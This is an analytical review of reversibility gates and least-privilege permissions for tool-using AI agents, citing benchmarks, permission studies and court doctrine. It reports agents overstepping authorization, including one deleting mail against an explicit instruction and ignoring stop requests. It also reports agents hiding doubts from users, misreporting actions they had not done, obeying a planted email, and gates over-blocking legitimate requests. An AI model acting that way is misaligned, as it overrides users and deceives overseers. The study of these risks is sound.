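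| Bounded reversibility | The same tool can reverse its own change while a condition holds | Changing the number of bags | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | Another action partly reverses the change and leaves a named loss | Changing flights and paying the price difference | *w*(1 − ℓ) |
| Irreversible consumption | The call uses up something that nobody can replace | Spending a single-use certificate | 0 |
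| External side effect | The call has an effect outside the system | Emailing a certificate | 0 |

The weight *w* is the curator's confidence in the entry, up to 1. The loss weight ℓ represents what the undo leaves behind, such as a fee or a record in an audit log, and runs from 0 to just under 1. If the curator is 90% confident that a cancellation works and gives its fee a loss weight of 0.1, the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.81.

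When the agent proposes one or more changes, the gate looks for an undo for each, starting with the last. It gives the whole sequence π the score of its weakest step *u*:

φ(π) = min φ(*u*), taken over every step *u* in π

The gate lets the calls run if this score is at least 0.80. The cancellation above would pass, but with a loss weight of 0.12 it would score 0.792 and fail. The curator therefore decides the label of such a call by choosing between two loss weights that would be hard to tell apart in practice.

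A single score also combines how much an undo loses with how likely it is to work. An undo that certainly works but has a loss weight of 0.19 scores 0.81, and so does one with no loss that the curator is only 81% sure will work. A principal might accept one and not the other. And because the gate uses only the weakest step, ten cancellations that each carry a fee get the same score as one. The software adds up the losses only to choose among undos that have already passed the gate.

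### When the gate helped and when it got in the way

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on tau2-bench with six models in three domains. For each combination of model and domain, they attempted 150 runs without a gate and 150 with POLAR, and discarded runs that ended in technical errors. The benchmark gives a reward when the agent handles the customer's request correctly, which it checks mostly by comparing the final database with the correct one.

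| Model | Airline, without → with the gate | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 0.28 → 0.39 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.13 → 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.35 → 0.46 | 0.21 → 0.11 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.37 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 → 0.45 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.09 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.27 |

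Mean reward rose in eight of the eighteen combinations. The clearest gains were in the airline domain, for the four models that did worst there without a gate. The two best models got less reward with the gate in both airline and retail, and in retail each lost more than half its reward. One of the eight gains, for Llama in retail, disappeared when Kang and colleagues compared only matching tasks and trials. All six models are much weaker than the best current ones, so the pattern is a bad sign for using this kind of gate with a strong agent.

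Kang and colleagues checked whether the results depended on the curator's numbers. For Qwen3 8B, they tried 58 combinations of loss weights, and the effect on reward never changed by more than 0.053, which is within the range of chance. This suggests that small errors in the weights matter little, but it doesn't show that the entries themselves are right.

The threshold matters more for which calls get through. Of 979 undos that the gate had accepted, 38% scored 1.00 and 30% scored 0.99. The rest relied on compensation, with 22% scoring 0.855 and 11% scoring 0.81. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 would therefore exclude all the compensable cases, almost a third of the total. Although the threshold looks like a technical setting, it in effect determines whether a change must be restorable or only compensable. In a separate test, 37% of recorded airline decisions had an undo that passed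 at 0.80, and 18% had one that passed at 0.85. Nobody measured the reward at other thresholds.

A further test varied what counted as an undo, using Qwen3 8B in the airline domain. Reward rose by 0.080 with the full list of relations, by 0.073 without compensation, and by 0.087 when the gate accepted only exact inverses. The airline list contains no exact inverses, so that last version refused almost every change. Since it worked just as well as the others, the reward hardly depends on how the gate defines reversibility, which is a bad sign for the definition.

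### Why reward doesn't measure harm prevented

An agent can score well in the airline domain by refusing requests, because many customers ask for things that the policy forbids and the right response is to change nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and 6% on the retail tasks. The tasks may differ somewhat between versions. Without a gate, the four weaker models all scored below 38% on airline tasks, so they might have done better by refusing every request. The two stronger models scored above 38% and had more to lose from refusals.

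The reward is also the same for very different outcomes. An agent gets zero if it cancels a flight against the policy, and zero if it fails to process a return the customer is entitled to. If the gate blocks a harmful call and the agent then makes another mistake, the reward is still zero and doesn't reflect the harm the gate prevented.

Nobody has judged which of the 1,745 calls that POLAR blocked were harmful. It blocked 910 because it found no undo and 833 because the curator had listed an external side effect. With gpt-oss-120B in retail, it blocked 150 attempts to return a delivered order and 103 attempts to exchange one. Many of these were probably ordinary requests. If the curator had listed returns as compensable with a high enough score, the gate would have let them through. Among airline calls, the gate blocked flight changes most often, because the search couldn't put together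 a complete undo, even though the paper's guide for curators gives changing a flight as an example of compensation.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) uses a more direct measure, counting runs in which an agent changed the database although the task called for no change. Without a gate, this happened in 19.3% of airline runs and 0.8% of retail runs. A retail gate would therefore have very few forbidden changes to prevent and many legitimate ones it could block, which fits POLAR's losses in retail. Im's gates checked whether the policy allowed a change, rather than whether anyone could undo it, and they didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes. They also rejected valid requests because the evidence they received often omitted the order's status or the customer's identity check.

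Most rules for agents would require the gate to ask a person about an irreversible call, but POLAR's results don't show how well that works. Kang and colleagues built a version that asks the customer to confirm, but did not report its rewards because the surviving records contradicted each other. Asking would probably recover many of the retail losses, since a customer who wants to return shoes will normally say yes. That customer would also say yes to a refund that the policy forbids, so the rule has to specify whose approval counts.

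### Agents that know an action can be undone

In both the replay and the POLAR tests, the gate receives information about reversibility. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested what happens when the agent receives it too. In one of their tasks, the agent must cancel a flight for a passenger named Sophia Silva. Its search returns one reservation but reports two matches, so it may be about to cancel the wrong person's flight.

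Zhao and colleagues argue that an agent may act on such an assumption if it has seen that the assumption is true, if the user has settled the matter, or if it tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. The last condition is close to the reasoning behind many reversibility rules.

In most of their experiments, the description of the cancellation tool said that the action was permanent. For 13 agents, all older than the newest models, they also tried a version that said the user could undo it at any time, and added a tool for restoring the record. They ran both versions in three situations, normally 80 times each:

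- The search showed one match and reported that there were two.
- The search tool's description warned that it returned only the first match.
- The user named one clearly identified record and then an ambiguous one, and the search listed both matches for the second.

In the last situation, four agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when they could undo the action. With the warning about the first match, three agents acted 29 to 38 points more often when they could undo it. The paper reports no comparable rise when the search gave a count, but it does report what agents told the user in that situation. Twelve of the 13 agents acted on the record they could see, and 11 of those 12 mentioned another match in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

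Acting more often isn't a mistake in itself, since a reversibility rule is meant to let agents take more chances, as people do with a refundable ticket. But the agents mostly didn't mention the doubt that made an undo necessary. The user would see a message that the reservation was cancelled and have no reason to check whose it was.

The measure of disclosure is rough, because it counted any message that named both records or contained a word such as "two", "both" or "another". A closing offer to help with another booking would probably have counted, so the agents may have disclosed even less than measured. The experiment also made undoing as easy as possible, with a dedicated tool and no deadline.

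The newest models may behave better. When the action was permanent and the search returned a second match, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra always opened the second record and never took the action. Zhao and colleagues didn't test these models with the undo available, so nobody knows whether it would make them less careful.

Even a careful agent can't disclose a doubt it has no reason to have. In another experiment, the researchers gave each customer in a retail benchmark a double with the same name and postcode, and the lookup returned the double first, with no sign that there was another match. The older agents changed the wrong account in 23% of conversations, usually without questioning whose it was. Two of the newest models changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five. The customer in the conversation can't see the other account, and its owner doesn't know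 anything has happened, so a cancelled order might go unnoticed until the parcel fails to arrive.

Preventing the mistake worked better than relying on someone to find it. When the lookup asked for the customer's street and returned an account only if it matched, agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when no double existed. If the customer knows the street and answers truthfully, this lookup can't lead to a change in the wrong account.

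### Whether anyone notices in time

A reversibility rule usually assumes that the chance of a mistake is the same whether or not an undo exists. The experiment with 13 agents suggests that this can be wrong, and a small calculation shows how much it matters. Take the earlier example in which 1% of actions are mistakes, an undo costs $40 and an unrecovered mistake costs $10,000. With a permanent action, the expected loss is $100 per action. Suppose the undo makes the agent twice as likely to act wrongly, and someone notices and reverses only half of the mistakes. The expected loss is then

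0.02 × [0.5 × $40 + 0.5 × $10,000] = $100.40

The undo has brought no benefit at all, although it works every time someone uses it.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) had 73 experienced users rate descriptions of agents' failures, and the failures they rated most severe were also those they rated hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions about scenarios rather than measurements, but they suggest that users may be least likely to notice, and so to undo, the failures that matter most. The same study classified 6,623 complaints about agents on Reddit. In 10% of them, the agent had reported doing something that it hadn't done, so a user who relied on the report wouldn't look for a mistake.

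According to *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered without help from 54.8% of errors in computer-use tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. Someone else has to find the rest, and *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that six of eight participants who could take over from an agent at any moment were still unsure when to look.

An unnoticed change can also stop being reversible. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent from Lovable, a service that builds apps, which wrote a login check that blocked the people it should have admitted and vice versa. More than 170 apps were released with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. A developer could have corrected the code at any time but could not have undone that disclosure.

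Waghmare and Sufi suggest that an agent should carry out restorable actions alone and then notify someone. The results from Zhao and colleagues are a reason not to let the agent word that notice. The gate can write it instead from its log of the calls and their results, stating which record changed, whether the search reported other matches, how to undo the change and by when. It could send notices only when something about a change looked doubtful, since people will soon ignore them if they get one for every edit.

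The organisation can also keep the reversibility label in the gate and leave it out of the tool's description. The agent would then have no reason to be less careful, but it couldn't use the undo when it found its own mistake. In the failing deployment, suppose the agent searches for old logs, and the search reports two directories but shows only one. The agent moves that one to another disk. A useful notice to the engineer would name both directories and give the deadline for moving the first one back. "Freed 40 GB of disk space" would be true but would give the engineer no reason to look further.

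## Comparing reversibility with necessary privilege

The agent could move the wrong log directory only because it had permission to move files. A reversibility gate leaves that permission in place and relies on someone to move the directory back. Under least privilege, an administrator would first have decided whether the repair needed the permission. The long list of specifications that reversibility requires counts against it only if necessary privilege requires fewer.

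### What "the least set of privileges necessary" leaves open

Before applying Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, an administrator has to decide what the job is and which methods the agent may use. "Fix the failing deployment" may mean only getting the website back up, or also repairing the fault, which can take more permissions. The permissions the agent needs also depend on how much anyone knows about the fault when the administrator sets them.

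It also depends on how finely the system divides permissions. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) criticises OAuth, a standard that web services use to give other programs limited access, because its permissions cover types of operation, not their details. A user who wants an agent to pay one $80 invoice may have to let it make any payment. The paper's alternative, PAuth, uses the user's request to determine which specific operations the agent may carry out. In the paper's tests, PAuth allowed every harmless task and blocked every hostile call. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that such requests can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated request may cover more than the user intended.

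Even after an administrator has settled all this, there may be no single least set. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, treats a task *T* as a set of operations and writes *A*(*F*) for everything that a set of permissions *F* allows. The permissions are sufficient if

*T* ⊆ *A*(*F*)

One sufficient set is smaller than another if everything it allows is also allowed by the other, which allows something more. Often neither of two sets is smaller, because each allows something the other doesn't. For example, either of two permissions lets an agent read a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service:

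| Permission | Operations allowed | Operations that change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| bigquery | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| cloud-platform.read-only | 565 | 61 | 27 |

An administrator worried about damage would choose the read-only permission, and one worried about leaks might choose the other.

Xu looked for such ties in the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. Between 30% and 33% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's mail, files and accounts, had no unique minimum, compared with 3.2% of Google tasks. The problem can therefore arise even when the task and the method are both fixed, but Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so these shares don't measure how often a working agent would meet it.

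Microsoft gives almost every permission a privilege level from 1 to 4, which could in principle break the ties. However, in the two main modes of access, both options have the same level in 67% and 74% of the tied pairs. In one such pair, for managing permission grants, one permission reaches 355 endpoints (addresses where programs can make requests) and the other reaches 11. A vendor could remove a tie by adding a permission that covers only what the two options have in common.

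Xu offered six frontier language models a mixture of minimal and larger sets and told them to choose the one that granted the least additional authority. They chose a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. In 22.1%, however, they passed over an option that was at least as good as their choice on all four of Xu's measures of risk and better on at least one. A benchmark that checks only for minimality would count most of those choices as correct.

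Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their design principles were not absolute rules and "serve best as warnings", with a violation being a reason to review the design. These problems might not have troubled them, because a reviewer can use a warning without the exact definition that software needs to grant permissions.

### What each criterion requires someone to specify

The two criteria need similar kinds of information:

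| | Necessary privilege | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| Result | What counts as completing the task | The state boundary |
| Means | The methods the agent may use | The undo actions within the principal's power |
| Uncertainty | What people know when they grant the permissions | How others may respond before the undo |
| Time | How long the agent keeps each permission | The deadline for the undo |
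| Size | How finely permissions divide, and how to compare two sets | The cost limit |
| Reliability | How often the agent must complete the task | How often the undo must work |

Neither list is clearly shorter. They differ mainly in how often someone has to fill them in. A company can decide once what restoring its customer database means, how long that may take and who will do it, and then apply those decisions to every task that touches the database. But it has to work out the necessary privilege again for each new task.

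### How permission systems estimate what a task needs

Several research systems try to automate that work. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a language model writes a policy for each request and ordinary software enforces it. In one example, the user asks the agent to read unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The policy lets the agent send mail only from the user's account, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deletion because the task doesn't involve any.

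To stop an attacker from influencing the policy, the model writes it without seeing untrusted material such as the text of emails. It therefore can't work out what an agent needs in order to "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email".

Tsai and Bagdasarian tried Conseca on 20 file and email tasks, with an agent that is now old:

| Policy | Tasks completed, average of five trials |
|---|---|
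| None | 14.0 |
| Everything allowed except deletion | 12.2 |
| Conseca | 12.0 |
| No changes allowed | 0.0 |

Conseca was the only policy that both let the agent work and stopped it from obeying a planted email's instruction to forward security messages. It allowed the forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. But Conseca also blocked steps that a task didn't strictly require, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary, and the agent then got stuck. A more capable agent would have found another way. So whether a permission is necessary can depend on the agent as well as the task, and on whether a fall from 14 completed tasks to 12 is acceptable.

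*MiniScope*, by Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), relies on calculation instead. According to Xu, it works out which OAuth permissions include which others, finds the lowest-scoring sufficient set under a cost model, and asks the user to approve it. The cost model also breaks ties, so whoever sets the scores decides what "least" privilege means. Xu recommends showing the user the tied alternatives too.

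A third approach is to predict permissions from the text of the task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* used 600 tasks from an invented company and a list of 15 permissions. On 100 tasks held back for testing, a small specialised model granted an unnecessary permission in 23% and withheld a necessary one in 21%. The figures for Claude Haiku 4.5, a general model, were 42% and 11%. The standard for real use, set before the experiments, was to withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and to have an average precision (the share of granted permissions that the task needed) of at least 0.90. Neither model met this standard at any setting.

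When an independent expert relabelled the tasks, agreement with the original labels was much higher (Cohen's kappa of 0.967) than any measured for reversibility labels. The comparison favours necessary privilege, because the labels came from a written company policy and there were only 15 permissions to choose from. Still, the result suggests that "necessary" can be well defined when the tasks are routine and the list of permissions is short.

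When work is less predictable, some systems don't try to determine all the necessary permissions in advance. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes Progent (2025), which narrows an agent's permissions automatically but widens them only with approval. The paper itself proposes lending permissions for limited periods. In its example, an agent reads the code of a failing build, asks for write access six minutes later when it is ready to make the repair, and gives up both permissions after another six minutes. If it had asked for both at the start, it would have held write access for 20 minutes. Under this approach, a permission has to be necessary for the next step rather than for the whole task. That is easier to judge, but someone or something has to judge it many more times.

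### Whether reversibility can be judged without knowing the purpose

One argument that reversibility is easier to determine than necessary privilege is that it doesn't depend on the task. An engineer can find out whether a snapshot restores a directory without knowing why an agent would delete it. An engineer who knows the system may be able to determine an action's reversibility for every task at once, even though the OWASP proposal was wrong to call reversibility intrinsic to the action.

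That holds for exact restoration once someone has drawn the state boundary. It is less true of compensation, because whether an outcome is acceptable depends on what the person needed it for. Suppose an agent cancels a traveller's flight by mistake and rebooks them at no cost for the following morning. The new flight is probably good enough for someone starting a two-week holiday but useless to someone going to a funeral on the afternoon of the original flight, even though the call, the airline and the cost of the undo are the same.

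A company can deal with most of this by setting standing limits, such as $50 and one working day. These limits reflect the company's general purposes, so the gate needn't interpret each task. They will be wrong for unusual tasks like the trip to the funeral, and the gate won't detect these unless someone marks them. Reversibility therefore still depends on the purpose of the task, but less than necessary privilege does.

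### Whether necessity can also be tested

The other argument for reversibility, that people can test it, also applies to necessity. They can test reversibility by running an undo and comparing the result with the earlier state, and necessity by taking a permission away and seeing whether the agent can still complete the task.

*Permission Denied* (2026) does something similar to check a benchmark for coding agents. The researchers first run the benchmark's solution to each task under their strictest security policy. If that solution fails, they try to write another that obeys the policy. If either solution works, the task doesn't need what the policy forbids. They count a task as blocked only when the policy forbids an action that the task requires. *SkillScope* (2026) looks for excess permissions in agent skills, which are packaged instructions and code for particular jobs. It also uses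 execution and replay to confirm that a suspicious action is unnecessary.

These tests follow the same logic as a test of an undo. One successful run without a permission proves that the permission was unnecessary in that case, and one successful undo proves that the action could be undone. A failure proves much less, because a method that nobody tried might work. This favours reversibility as a rule for letting agents act alone, because an engineer can support the label "restorable" with one successful undo, but can show that a permission is necessary only by ruling out every other method. In practice, administrators settle for the smallest set of permissions that anyone has got to work.

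Testing permissions one at a time can also mislead. Suppose the agent repairing the failing deployment can free space either by deleting logs or by enlarging the disk. Each permission looks unnecessary because the agent can use the other, but the repair fails if it loses both. The database and its backup posed the same problem for reversibility, since deleting either was recoverable but deleting both was not. An administrator can avoid the mistake by removing each permission in turn and restoring it only if the task fails without it. The task then needs every permission that remains, but which permissions remain depends on the order of the tests.

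Removal tests work best for tasks that recur. Nobody can rerun a one-off repair with fewer permissions to see which ones it needed, although a test on a snapshot from last week's repair may still be valid for this week's. Many researchers avoid this problem by deciding in advance what authority a task needs. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) does this for each task and trains a small model to stay within the limits. In a study of 400 tasks, the training reduced the use of excess authority by about seven percentage points. Xu reports that another benchmark, ToolPrivBench, excludes cases in which it was unclear which option had more privilege. Good results on such tests are therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle unclear cases.

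### A reversible action can do more harm than an irreversible one

Suppose an agent switches off a hospital's telephone lines and switches them back on 20 minutes later. Every setting is restored, but nobody could reach the emergency department by phone during those 20 minutes. By contrast, an agent that sends a colleague a thank-you note has taken an action that nobody can undo but that almost certainly does no harm.

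It is better to record the outage's severity separately than to call the outage irreversible because nobody can restore the missed calls. A state boundary wide enough to include those calls would make nearly every action irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi do not treat reversibility as a substitute for severity, because an action may hurt people before anyone compensates for it.

In the hospital example, an agent that answers patients' emails doesn't need to control the telephone lines. Under least privilege, an administrator can therefore withhold that permission without estimating how harmful an outage would be, which a test of reversibility can't offer. A system based on least privilege may still need to consider reversibility. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* limits how much authority an agent holds and for how long, but an agent can disclose a secret in a few seconds.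 The paper therefore recommends that organisations forbid authority whose misuse nobody could undo, or require approval for each use.

### "Clear out my inbox"

Suppose a user gives an agent this instruction, and the mail service keeps deleted messages in a bin for 30 days.

| What the agent might do | When the task requires it | Whether the user can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Archive old messages | If the user wants an empty screen | Yes, if the agent lists what it archived |
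| Move messages to the bin | If the user wants to get rid of them | Yes, for 30 days |
| Delete messages permanently | If the user wants nobody to find them | No |
| Answer messages that need a reply | If "clear" means dealing with them | No |
| Unsubscribe from newsletters | If the inbox should stay clear | Usually, by subscribing again |

Nobody can complete the middle column without asking the user. Knowing the available permissions doesn't help much, because Gmail has 14 permissions and Xu found a group of seven in which none includes another. An engineer who knows the mail service could fill in most of the right-hand column without meeting the user. The main uncertainty is whether the user will notice a missing message within 30 days.

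For this request, reversibility leaves less to interpretation than necessary privilege does, but it covers only whether an action can be undone. A gate might let the agent archive 8,000 messages because all of them can be restored, even though the user meant only the newsletters and now won't see an invoice due on Friday. Sometimes the user wants an action to be irreversible. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that people delete email both to clear out junk and to erase something sensitive. In the second case, the agent hasn't finished the task if a copy remains in the bin.

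A real case shows why neither criterion can replace the user's instructions. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent in February 2026 to suggest what to archive or delete in an inbox, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting mail anyway, apparently because it lost that instruction when it compressed a large amount of mail to fit its working memory. It ignored Yue's messages to stop, and Yue had to run to the computer to halt it.

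Under necessary privilege, the agent would have had only permission to read, which is all it needed to make suggestions, so it couldn't have deleted anything. A gate that lets restorable actions run without approval might have allowed it to move every message to the bin, against an explicit instruction. A reversibility label should therefore decide only whether an action the user has already authorised needs a further check.

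The distinction matters because agents often exceed their authorization without doing obvious damage. SmarterArticles reports that four frontier models acted outside the user's authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs on AuthorizationBench. They did so slightly more often when no obvious harm followed (20.8%) than when it did (17.9%). The tasks came from situations known to lead agents to overstep, so the rates for ordinary work are probably lower.

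### Irreparable harm in court

American judges have applied a similar criterion for much longer. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Courts traditionally grant one only if the person asking would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that paying money later could not adequately repair. As with an agent's gate, the court intervenes beforehand only if a remedy afterwards would be inadequate.

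The law professor Douglas Laycock examined more than 1,400 cases for *The Death of the Irreparable Injury Rule* (1990) and concluded that the rule hardly ever decided whether a court granted a permanent injunction, the kind that follows a full trial. Judges treated money as adequate only if it could buy a replacement for the specific thing the person had lost. That made almost any loss irreparable if a judge wanted to prevent it, including the loss of land, privacy or a vote. Laycock found that judges who refused an injunction usually had another reason, such as excessive hardship for the other side, but said they refused because money was adequate.

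Laycock thought the test mattered more for preliminary injunctions, which last only until the court decides the case. An agent's gate is more like these, because it also has to allow or block an action before anyone knows whether the action is a mistake.

Later events suggest that the rule still had some force. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court required patent owners to show irreparable injury before they could get a permanent injunction. Lower courts had been granting these injunctions almost automatically. Gergen, Golden and Smith argued in *The Supreme Court's Accidental Revolution?* (2012) that the *eBay* test departed from traditional practice and was changing the law well beyond patents. Samuel Bray, in *The System of Equitable Remedies* (2016), defended the old separation between injunctions and awards of money, partly because injunctions can require a court to supervise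 people over time.

Two cases about government jobs show how much the result depends on which loss a court considers. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a dismissed employee's lost income and damaged reputation fell far short of irreparable injury. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), employees faced dismissal because they didn't belong to the sheriff's party. The leading opinion found that losing the freedom of political belief and association, even briefly, is an irreparable injury. Both cases involved job loss, but in *Elrod* the court considered a different loss or, in the terms used for agents, drew a different state boundary. The cases also show that severity and reparability are different, since months without pay may do a person more practical harm than a brief restriction of their political freedom.

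A loss of money can be irreparable if nobody can get the money back. In *Department of Education v. California* (2025), the Supreme Court let the government stop paying certain teacher-training grants while a lawsuit continued, partly because the government was unlikely to recover the money once it had paid. A payment by an agent raises the same issue, because the principal may have no power to obtain a refund even if one is theoretically possible.

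Courts have made the irreparable-harm test workable by adding requirements. Since *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), anyone seeking a preliminary injunction has had to show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. The judge must also consider who will probably win the case, the hardship to each side and the public interest, so irreparability alone never decides the matter. After *eBay*, courts disagreed about whether to presume that trademark infringement causes irreparable harm, and in 2020 Congress required them to presume it unless the other side proves otherwise. A gate that treats an AI agent's action as irreversible until someone shows otherwise works the same way.
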